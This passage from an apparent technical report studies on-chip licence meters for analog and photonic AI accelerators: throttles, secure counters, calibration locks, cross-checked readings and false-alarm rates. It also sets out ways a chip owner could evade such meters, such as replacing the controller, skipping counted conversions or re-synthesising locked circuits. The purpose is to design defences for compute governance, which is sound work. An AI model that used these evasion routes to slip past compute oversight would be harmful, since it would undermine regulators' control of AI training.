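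Some proposals would estimate the number of operations from a facility's energy use. The table shows how uncertain that estimate becomes if the hardware type is unknown. It assumes that all 3,600 kilowatt-hours go to computation at the stated energy per MAC, and compares the result with the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that once triggered US reporting requirements.

| Hardware and workload | Energy per MAC (picojoules) | MACs per day | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
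|---|---|---|---|
| MobileBERT on memory arrays, unsorted (simulated) | 16.3 | 8.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 172 years |
| Nvidia A100, as Anderson and colleagues assume | 0.3 | 4.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 3.2 years |
| Reference core | 0.02 | 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 77 days |
| Proposed optical machine, 530-billion-parameter model | 0.0021 | 6.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 days |

The last row uses an estimate for running a finished model, and training would use more energy per MAC. Even so, a power threshold based on GPUs could miss a facility full of much more efficient analog hardware. Inspectors would need to know which chips were inside to interpret the meter readings. Any on-site generators would also need meters.

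Power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or other heavy computing. Ansari reported in April 2026 that no published study had quantified the false positive rate of power-based training detection. Classifiers that also used network traffic and chip activity had identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but their performance against deliberate evasion was unknown.

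False positives matter because most large computing facilities may not be training AI models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 facilities are training them, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 19 training sites and 49 sites that are not training models. Photonic hardware could raise the error rate. If lasers and heaters drew most of a site's power whether or not its cores were working, the power record would look much the same during a training run as on an idle day.

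## Keeping the meter attached to the core it measures

A count of conversions, weight loads, clock cycles or joules can limit a core's use only if it reaches a circuit that can slow or stop the core. The owner has the chip, so the count could be lost at any step before it reaches that circuit. In analog and photonic cores, the component that multiplies may also be separate from the component that counts, a weakness that digital chips mostly lack.

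### From one conversion to a stopped core

The table shows the steps by which a single ADC conversion passes through a licence meter. The steps are the same for the other proxies, with a different signal in the first row.

| Step | What happens | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | An ADC marks the end of a conversion | The wire to the counter, and that no ADC lacks one |
| Counter | The count changes by one | That the owner cannot reset it |
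| Stored record | The chip saves whatever must outlast a power cut | That nobody can restore an older record |
| Comparison | The licence logic compares the count with the allowance | That the comparison keeps running |
| Throttle | The core slows down or stops | That the core is useless without the part that the throttle controls |

Some of these steps need only ordinary care. For example, a 32-bit counter on the reference core's ADCs would overflow and restart from zero after 1.7 seconds, but a 64-bit counter would take 228 years to overflow.

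The comparison does not have to be very frequent either. An allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> conversions would last the reference core about 4.5 days, and a check once a second could let through at most one extra second of work. But if an owner finds a way to use the chip without triggering the check, the undercount has no limit. Petrie suggests tying the check to operations that happen often and are difficult to disable.

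Ansari describes a partial throttle, a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, a million reference cores would need about 240 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, instead of 2.4 years. But 1% of a large cluster could still run a finished model for some users.

### Why performance counters are not secure meters

AI chips already count many of their own operations. According to Ansari, the performance counters on Nvidia's H100 track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on two kinds of link. These counters exist for debugging, so users can reset them.

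O'Gara and colleagues point out that a licence meter can't allow this. They use the term "secure meter" for a counter that tracks the same kinds of events but stays outside the user's control. It resets only under permitted conditions, such as licence renewal.

An analog chip would need secure meters for events that existing counters on digital chips do not cover, such as conversions. A small controller described earlier counts programming pulses in a register that software can read but not write, so the basic circuit is not unusual. A chip could also keep ordinary counters for debugging, as long as resetting them did not change the secure meter.

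### Keeping the record through a power cut

A counter that changes billions of times a second needs fast memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues therefore discuss monotonic counters, which can only go up and which keep their value without power.

Flash memory would preserve the count, but it is slow to write and wears out. If its cells survive 100,000 writes, they would last about ten weeks with the count saved every minute, or about eleven years with it saved every hour. O'Gara and colleagues suggest hourly saves as a compromise, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest count when the power supply fails.

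If that last save failed, the record would lose up to an hour of use, or about 9 trillion conversions on the reference core. To prevent this, the chip could add a full hour's worth of conversions to the saved value whenever it restarted without a proper final save. The record would then never be too low, but an honest owner would lose about half an hour of allowance, on average, each time.

Petrie's countdown largely avoids the problem, because the owner can only lose some of the allowance in a power cut. Only the record of used licences has to be permanent. Storing that record in the one-time fuses mentioned earlier prevents an owner from restoring an older copy. A signature alone would not prevent this, because the older copy's signature would also be valid. O'Gara and colleagues describe burning one fuse for each step of a count, which suits licences but not conversions.

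Petrie suggests that a chip with no secure memory could generate a request containing random data each time it starts, then wait for the regulator to sign it. An old reply would not match the new request.

### Three places to put the meter

Ansari distinguishes three designs for metering on a chip: thousands of small blocks spread across it, one processor in a protected enclosure, and existing performance counters with licence logic added.

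In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes small blocks built into the chip. Each block generates a random number, checks that the licence it receives carries a valid signature for that number, and adds the licensed amount to its own allowance. It also performs a small but essential part of the chip's normal logic, such as addition or data routing. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops performing that logic. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

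The design's strength is that an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Ansari says its weakness is that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single boundary protecting them.

Three of the assumptions behind this design look weaker on an analog chip:

- Blocks are small compared with an H100, but not compared with an array. The reference core has 65,536 cells, so a block for every array could take up more area than the cells themselves. One block would have to control many arrays.
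- On a digital chip, a few broken parts can ruin the whole computation. If each block on an analog chip controlled its own group of arrays, an attacker who defeated a tenth of the blocks could still use a tenth of the arrays. It would be better to put blocks in the shared logic that combines results, so that every result has to pass through several of them.
- Petrie counts on transistors smaller than most circuit-editing tools can resolve, as in manufacturing processes below 7 nanometres. The IBM chip and the memory-digitising test chip described earlier used 14 and 65 nanometres.

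The second design, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), uses a "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator from inside a secure enclosure (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). For checking past use, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering. If it also has to guarantee future behaviour, it must be able to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker gets through. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure.

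In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, the guarantee processor sits in the accelerator's data path, so the accelerator's internal operation does not have to be trusted. This works less well if an analog chip computes a lot between receiving data and sending it out. When IBM's chip ran its keyword network, 1,024 inputs produced 12 outputs after about 793,000 MACs. A network with more layers could have the same number of inputs and outputs, so traffic at the edge of the chip would not reveal the extra computation. The guarantee processor would also need trustworthy counts from inside the chip, or a verified description of the network.

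Repurposed performance counters would be the cheapest option, since the circuits already exist. Ansari suggests using them in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and using enclosed processors for international verification. None of this is ready yet. Ansari cites an assessment that rates the technological readiness of on-chip mechanisms as low because no working prototypes exist.

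Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier AI development. Changing the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and the rest is the time older chips take to become obsolete. That wait might be much shorter for analog hardware because few large analog chips exist to replace, so an early requirement could cover most of the analog chips that ever matter.

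### What to switch off in an analog core

The throttle can interrupt the arithmetic on a digital chip, but an analog array has no equivalent switch for each multiplication, so the throttle has to control something around the array.

| What the throttle controls | Effect when the allowance runs out | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Converters | Digital results stop almost at once | Results that move between arrays in analog form |
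| Weight writing | The owner cannot load or train another model | The model already in the array keeps running |
| Calibration | Accuracy falls as the hardware drifts | The effect is slow, and the owner may be able to recalibrate |

Converters seem the best choice for most cores. They operate constantly, so they fit Petrie's advice about frequent operations, and the owner needs their output. The throttle would also have to cover analog read-outs in chips that pass results between arrays.

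A single "enable" wire to the converters would be a weak control, because one circuit change could override it. In the off-switch design, the security block does part of the circuit's work itself. For a successive-approximation ADC, it could run some of the logic that decides each bit. An attacker would then have to replace that logic in every converter instead of just supplying a missing signal.

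Controlling weight writes suits a licence that targets only training. *Range-Controlled Floating-Gate Transistors* describes a related lock for analog circuits tuned with the type of transistor used in flash memory. The owner can program the transistors only within a narrow range until they have passed through a secret sequence of voltages. A similar lock might prevent an owner from writing usable weights to a flash array, although the paper does not propose this use.

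### Driving the array with other electronics

Even if all of this works and the controller stops exactly when it should, an owner might disconnect the array and connect it to another controller that has no meter. The original meter would then record none of the array's use, so the undercount would have no limit.

This would be very difficult on a digital chip, where the arithmetic units share silicon with the logic that controls them. But an analog array produces the same currents whichever circuit applies the voltages, and a photonic die may contain no digital logic. Researchers already operate photonic chips with outside equipment, such as the separate light source and shared receiver in the FieldCore experiments.

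Those experiments also show why a working demonstration is far from a practical evasion. FieldCore is a 4 by 4 chip, and the three-layer optical network described earlier has 132 adjustable parameters. A 256 by 256 photonic core with one tunable component per weight would have 65,536 settings to control, and each would need its own connection unless the die included circuits for addressing them in groups.

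Memory arrays have fewer connections because their cells share rows and columns. If all the converters were on another die, the reference core would need 512 analog connections. A chip with 256 such arrays would need about 131,000, each carrying a small signal that longer wires could spoil. For every chip, the owner would also have to separate dies that the manufacturer had bonded together, fit the new controller and calibrate the result.

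The cost per chip depends on how many chips the owner has, because one new controller design could serve all of them. Petrie's main threat model is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That allows up to $100,000 per chip, which might well be enough for a custom controller and repackaging.

A regulator should put the meter on whichever die would be hardest for the owner to replace. If the meter is on the controller, an owner who can buy or make fast converters and control logic but cannot get good arrays has reason to replace the controller. The owner gains much less from replacing it if photonic dies are easy to make and the electronics are scarce, because the meter is already on the part they need.

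### Same die, matched parts or a sealed package

Building the meter, converters and array on one die prevents anyone from swapping the controller. Parts added later are easier to disconnect. Petrie and Aarne list two benefits of integration that apply directly to an analog core. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to modify, and because the manufacturer makes the meter and core together, nobody can divert unfinished chips before the meter is added.

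Many memory arrays already share a die with their converters, so the risk of separating converters from the core mostly concerns photonic cores. Some photonic chips also combine light and electronics on one die, including the asynchronous accelerator described earlier, whose photodetectors and modulators work together within each step. But a regulator who required a single die would rule out designs whose photonic and electronic parts are made separately, each in the process that suits it.

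Pairing is a less restrictive option, in which the controller would check the array's identity and operate only with that array. This protects against counterfeit arrays, but an owner evading a licence would keep the array and replace the controller, and a passive array cannot reject a controller. Pairing would work only if the array's die also contained an active circuit that blocked its inputs or outputs without a valid signal, which would bring back part of the cost of integration.

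A sealed enclosure around both dies would protect a passive array. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that produce a cryptographic key from measurements of their own physical structure. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the key and anything encrypted under it are lost. For an analog core, the encrypted information could include calibration data.

They also mention blowing the fuses that hold calibration constants as one way to make a chip useless after tampering. This could hurt an analog core more than a digital one, because every multiplication in an analog core depends on calibration. The chip would stay useless until the owner worked out the constants again, if that were possible.

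### Locks on mixed-signal circuits

Chip designers have spent years developing locks to prevent piracy of circuits that combine analog and digital parts. Some of these techniques could also tie a licence to an analog core.

In *MixLock*, Leonhard, Yasin and colleagues (2019) lock the digital section of an ADC so that it works properly only with a secret key. Any other key makes it add errors to the converter's output. They tested this on a simulated ADC for radio signals, which had a signal-to-noise ratio of 70 decibels with the correct key and needed at least 65. None of 1,000 random wrong keys met that requirement. With their main technique, every wrong key lowered the ratio by at least 54.5 decibels, to about 15.5 or less.

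The lock increased the ADC's area by 6.7% and its power by 9.8%. The team had to choose the correct key carefully, because with some choices, some wrong keys did too little damage to the test signal. Leonhard, Limaye and colleagues later reported hardware measurements and an audio demonstration in *Digitally-Assisted Mixed-Signal Circuit Security* (2021).

A neural network may tolerate errors that would ruin a radio. Engineers estimate an ADC's effective resolution in bits by subtracting 1.76 from its signal-to-noise ratio in decibels and dividing by 6.02. This gives about 11.3 bits with the correct key and at most 2.3 with a wrong one. Networks trained for very coarse sums have worked with even fewer distinguishable levels, though the errors from a wrong key may be harder to tolerate than simple rounding.

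*Anti-Piracy of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits in FD-SOI*, by Tlili, Sayed and colleagues, shows the problem more clearly. Its lock uses a 168-bit key to hide the voltages that adjust a converter's transistors. With the correct key, the signal-to-noise ratio is 46 decibels. In the better of two versions, the least damaging wrong key lowered it by 17.3 decibels, to 28.7. That fails the 40-decibel requirement but still gives about 4.5 bits of precision, which might be enough for a company that trained its models to work at that precision. A lock for AI hardware would need testing on networks trained to work with the wrong key.

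Attackers have also found ways around some locks. *Breaking Analog Biasing Locking Techniques via Re-Synthesis* reports an attack on all locks that act on a circuit's biasing (the steady voltages and currents that set its operating point). The attacker uses an optimisation program to design new biasing circuits, without needing the key or a deep understanding of the chip. *Practical Performance of Analog Attack Techniques* (2022) cautions that published attacks tend to assume ideal conditions, in which the attacker knows everything about the chip except the key.

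Leonhard and colleagues concede that an attacker could replace MixLock's entire digital section with an unlocked one. They consider this unattractive because it takes expertise and a lot of redesign, which pirates copy chips to avoid. That argument is weaker for licence evasion, because an owner who wants to train a forbidden model is after computing power and may accept the redesign work. But a pirate can manufacture a new chip without the lock, while the owner of a finished chip cannot change the circuits on its die. MixLock therefore seems more useful for licensing when the array and the converters are inseparable.

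### Calibration data as a licence key

An analog core needs the right settings to work, even without an added lock. In *Towards Provably-Secure Analog and Mixed-Signal Locking Against Overproduction*, Jayasankaran, Sanabria Borbon and colleagues (2018) use this by leaving manufacturing variations uncorrected until the chip receives the correct key. *Locking by Untuning* uses the settings themselves as the key, which adds no circuits, area or power. Its example is an ADC with 194 bits of settings.

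A licence could work the same way, with the chip receiving or computing its calibration data only while it had an allowance. This would suit photonic cores best, since they already need frequent calibration. A replacement controller would start without the calibration data, so the method directly targets the separability problem. Because the data differs from chip to chip, stealing one set would unlock only one chip.

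But the correct settings are a physical property of the chip, and an owner who has the chip can measure them. *Locking by Untuning* relies on the calibration algorithm staying secret. Tlili and colleagues say the algorithm must be too complex for an attacker to devise or rebuild in hardware, and note that designs do not always meet this requirement. An owner with a working algorithm could presumably calibrate every chip of the same design.

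Training on the chip could also replace some of the calibration. The team that built the three-layer optical network adjusted its weights using the chip's own outputs, so training could compensate for hardware imperfections. An owner who trains models on the chip may therefore need less of the manufacturer's calibration than one who loads a finished model, although training is the use a regulator would most want to stop.

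Withholding calibration data also doesn't limit use exactly, because an owner could keep using the last valid settings until the core drifted too far. That might take minutes on a poorly stabilised photonic chip or much longer on a memory array. Withholding calibration would be a reasonable additional penalty when a licence expires, with the converters as the main throttle. No published work appears to have tested either method on an analog AI core under a licence.

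### Precedents for metered hardware

Intel On Demand, the closest commercial precedent, shows that customers can accept locked functions on their own hardware. It is weaker evidence for a usage meter because the licences O'Gara and colleagues describe unlock functions and do not charge for an amount of computation. A company that pays for a feature also has less to gain from an attack than one that wants to train a prohibited model.

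Sensors that detect recycled chips are closer to a meter. Criminals remove used chips from old equipment and sell them as new, and Leonhard and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014) on small on-chip sensors that can identify these chips. Such a sensor needs a lasting trace of past use that a dishonest seller cannot easily erase. But it only has to tell a used chip from a new one, while a licence needs a running total of use and a way to act on it.

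The phrase "hardware metering" has an older meaning, which is counting the chips a factory makes rather than measuring how much each one computes. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) uses it in this older sense. If every chip leaves the factory locked and only the designer can unlock it, the factory can't secretly sell extra copies. A licensing regulator would want this count too, since a limit on each chip's use does little to limit total use if nobody knows how many chips exist.

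Leonhard and colleagues adapt that scheme for MixLock. Each chip generates its own identification key, and the user receives a different key. Unlocking the converter requires both. They suggest that reloading the user's key at every start would help against recycled chips. For a usage licence, the secure meter could hold the user's key instead and stop supplying it to the converters when the allowance runs out.

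## Checking several meters against one another

A chip could record several quantities and compare them, since an owner who finds a way to lower one reading may leave the others unchanged. Kulp and colleagues suggested this for digital chips, and Petrie thinks it could make tampering with a meter much more complicated. A failed check would carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance, as in his comparison of clocks. He rates redundant meters as medium in importance, below firmware verification and secure memory. O'Gara and colleagues say that a regulator with several readings can also adapt if the main inputs to AI development change.

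The proposal rests on three premises:

1. A change that lowers one reading does not lower the others by the same factor.
2. Honest use keeps the ratios between readings within known limits.
3. False alarms are rare enough for owners to tolerate.

### Four readings of the same work

Suppose the reference core makes 10<sup>10</sup> passes at full speed, with 1,000 passes per weight load, which takes 1,000 seconds and performs 6.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> MACs. Suppose ADCs use 60% of the core's energy when it is busy, and the other 40% is a constant draw. The table shows what four meters would record for this work, and for the same number of MACs with one change at a time.

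| Change | ADC conversions | Clock cycles | Weight loads | Joules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 13.1 |
| 10,000 passes per load | 2.56 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 13.1 |
| 10 cycles per pass, at the same pass rate | 2.56 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 13.1 |
| Columns add up four blocks before each read-out | 6.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 7.2 |
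| ADCs use two fewer bits | 2.56 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 7.2 |
| Counter misses three conversions in four | 6.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 13.1 |

The fourth and last rows both show 6.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> conversions, but their energy readings differ because converters that the counter misses still draw power.

The fourth row is for a core whose other cells already hold the additional blocks of weights. If the core had to rewrite the same cells before every pass, it would make 10<sup>10</sup> loads, a thousand times as many as before. The weight-loading meter would then record a change that the conversion meter undercounts.

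Comparing the four readings cannot detect a change that divides them all by the same number, because the ratios between them stay the same. No single change in the table does this, but an owner could combine several to do so.

### Readings that fall together

Conversions and energy are the least independent pair when a core skips conversions. If the number of conversions falls by a factor k, and ADCs used a share s of the energy beforehand, the energy per recorded conversion rises by a factor of

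k(1 − s) + s

This is 2.2 when k is 4 and s is 0.6, but only 1.45 when s is 0.85, the highest share reported for a memory-array system. If the two readings agree, the conversion counter is probably working, but the number of MACs per conversion could still be wrong.

Adding the cycle count doesn't settle the matter, because the clock keeps running while a core is idle. A core run honestly that works a quarter of the time for 1,000 seconds makes 6.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> conversions, counts 10<sup>12</sup> cycles and uses 7.2 joules. The fourth row shows the same readings for a core that did four times as much work. The load counts could match too, since the owner chooses the batch size. The energy readings match exactly only if everything except the ADCs draws constant power, as assumed here. If half of that 40% followed the workload instead, the honestly run core would use 5.2 joules, and a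 precise meter might detect the difference.

Conversions and clock cycles are the most nearly independent pair. Conversions increase with the number of results that leave the array, cycles increase with time, and no change in the table lowers both. An owner would need different kinds of access to reduce conversions and to slow the control clock. Energy is less independent of either count because it includes both the converters' consumption and a constant draw that adds up over time. Weight loads are independent of everything else, but the number of conversions per load has no upper limit, so comparing loads with conversions reveals little.

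Comparing the conversion count with the clock count gives a firm check only when the ratio is too high. The reference core can make at most 2.56 conversions per cycle, so a reading of 25.6 would show that the clock had slowed or that someone had changed the core. A low reading could just mean that the core was idle. The two counters would need separate circuits and reset controls, or one attack could disable both.

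### How far honest readings vary

A check needs limits for each ratio, and these may have to be wide to allow for honest use. The fully busy core uses 5.1 picojoules per conversion. This rises to 8.2 if the core is busy only 40% of the time, and falls to 2.8 if it stays fully busy but its ADCs use two fewer bits. Limits that allow both cases span a 2.9-fold range, so an owner who could alter the conversion counter might hide about two thirds of the conversions of a busy, low-precision core. Recording the ADC resolution and idle time would allow tighter limits.

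The input data affects power much less. In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) simulated an analog chip that recognises handwritten digits. Its mean power ranged from 4.60 to 4.68 watts depending on the digit, a spread of under 2%, though the network was small.

Drift, recalibration, temperature and ageing can also shift the ratios. The regulator could let the limits follow these changes, but would have to cap the total movement. Without a cap, if the limits could move by 2% with each of Petrie's 11.6-day sample licences, an owner could shift a ratio by a factor of two in about 13 months.

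Setting limits from recordings of normal use creates another weakness, which Kimpson (2026) tested on one Nvidia H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A probe on the supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a model only to permitted work (inference and idling), then used separate recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. The model flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing forbidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

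When Kimpson left idling out of both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. An inspector would notice that failure at once. But when the model had learned only one type of inference and the threshold recordings also included idling, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. A regulator who widens a meter's limits to stop complaints about an unusual but lawful workload could make the same mistake.

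Kimpson suggests testing the monitor by giving it work known to be training. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. A certifier could similarly disconnect a counter on a test chip and confirm that the check fails. Such tests can miss some faults. When Kimpson added a little training to the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still flagged training run openly but missed some training hidden beside inference.

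### False alarms in a cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose each chip in a cluster of 10,000 compares three ratios every hour. That makes 720,000 comparisons a day. For the cluster to average one false alarm a month, the chance of one in each comparison must be about 1 in 22 million.

If honest errors follow a normal distribution, the limits must then be about 5.5 standard deviations from the expected value. With a standard deviation of 3%, the limits allow errors of about 16%. A reading could be that far below the true figure without causing an alarm, which gives an undercount factor of about 1.2.

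Real errors would not all be random. For example, a cooling fault could affect hundreds of chips at once and last for hours. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong, which filters out brief errors but not lasting ones.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. If each alarm cancelled the remaining allowance, a licence meant to last 11.6 days would last about nine hours on average. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and Kimpson did not design the monitor to cancel licences. But the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower for automatic cancellation to be practical.

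A milder response would avoid most of the harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors record the power draw and network activity of approved workloads, and review the code again if later readings differ significantly. A licensing regulator could respond to doubtful ratios with a similar review, and cancel allowances only for readings that no untampered core could produce, such as 25.6 conversions per cycle. This would work for owners who accept inspections, but not for smuggled chips.

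Measurements outside the chip could help explain an alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking power readings against a site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat emissions. An owner cannot change these measurements by altering a chip's counter, but they are too coarse to reveal a few chips that under-report their energy use. If 100 of 10,000 identical chips reported half their true energy, the reported total would be only 0.5% too low. The paper also notes that measuring each chip gives smaller errors but might require new equipment between every chip and its power supply.

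### What a power trace reveals

A record of power over time contains much more information than a total in joules. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, used simulated traces to work out the structure of a network stored in an analog chip. Each array has 128 columns, which four ADCs read in up to 16 rounds. The trace shows when the ADCs are working. In one array they stopped after 12 rounds, which meant 96 columns were in use. Average power indicated roughly how many rows were in use.

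Wang and colleagues present this as an attack on trade secrets, but a meter could use the same signals. Using the power supply to count rounds of conversion would check the conversion counter without relying on its wires. Combining the number of rows with the number of columns would also put an upper limit on the MACs in each pass.

The method needs a separate, detailed trace for each array and an attacker who can hold back the next input until the chip has finished the current one. Wang and colleagues could identify the columns despite 2 milliwatts of noise when they sampled 10 billion times a second. At 200 million samples a second, the method failed on fully connected layers even without noise. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 samples a second, which was enough to recognise training on a GPU but a thousand times too slow for this method. A sensor inside the chip would have the best chance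 of obtaining such traces from a product with thousands of arrays working at once.

Even a detailed power trace may not tightly limit the amount of work a core could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses ranges for a few physical quantities to derive an upper bound on the hidden computation that a power trace allows. Such a bound would probably be loose for an analog core because the energy per MAC varies so widely.

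Traces can also expose the owner's data. *PowerGAN* (2023) reports reconstructing patients' brain scans from the power consumption of an analog chip used to detect tumours, without knowledge of the neural network. The reconstruction worked even when the noise had a standard deviation of 20% of the maximum signal. There is less evidence from real analog hardware, and the survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) calls for tests under realistic conditions.

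Owners may therefore want to hide their traces, and the methods for hiding them affect the meters differently. Chowdhury and colleagues add a random load of 0.2 to 0.4 watts during each inference, which raises power use by about 6.5%. This obscures individual traces, but the randomness averages out over millions of inferences, so an energy meter could correct for the added load. Wang and colleagues suggest making converters process unused columns too. On the reference core, a layer that used 64 of the 256 columns would then make four times as many conversions, all of which would count toward the owner's metered use.

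Making the comparison on the chip would reduce the conflict. O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing rules on the chip so that owners have to share less data. The chip could compare its own trace with its counters, delete the trace and report only whether the two agreed.

### Charging by the highest reading or by a formula

The chip can also calculate the charge directly from several meters. It would convert each reading into MACs at the rate for a full, busy core, then charge for the highest figure or a weighted average. The next table gives each figure as a multiple of the true number of MACs. It leaves out weight loads because no single rate converts them to MACs.

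| Situation | Conversions | Cycles | Energy | Highest | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always busy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Busy 40% of the time | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Four blocks per read-out | 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Conversion counter silent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ten times fewer cycles | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Four blocks per read-out and ten times fewer cycles | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3 |

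Charging by the highest reading gives better protection. An owner gains nothing unless every reading falls, and the chip doesn't have to distinguish faults from attacks when the readings don't match. But most cores are idle some of the time, so the cycle count would usually be highest and the licence would in effect limit time.

The regulator could avoid this by setting the cycle and energy rates for cores that are busy 40% of the time, so that their owners pay the right amount. But the owner of an always-busy core that added up four blocks per read-out would then pay for only 40% of its work, an undercount by a factor of 2.5.

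A weighted average smooths out small errors in individual meters, but any meter that stops recording lowers the charge by its share. A regulator would take a greater risk by estimating the constant draw from the cycle count and subtracting it from the energy reading so that owners did not pay for idle time. This would be exact for the honest core in the second row. But if the control clock ran twice as fast without speeding up the passes, the formula would subtract twice the true constant draw and charge an always-busy core for a third of its work. A formula is safer if a higher reading never lowers the charge.
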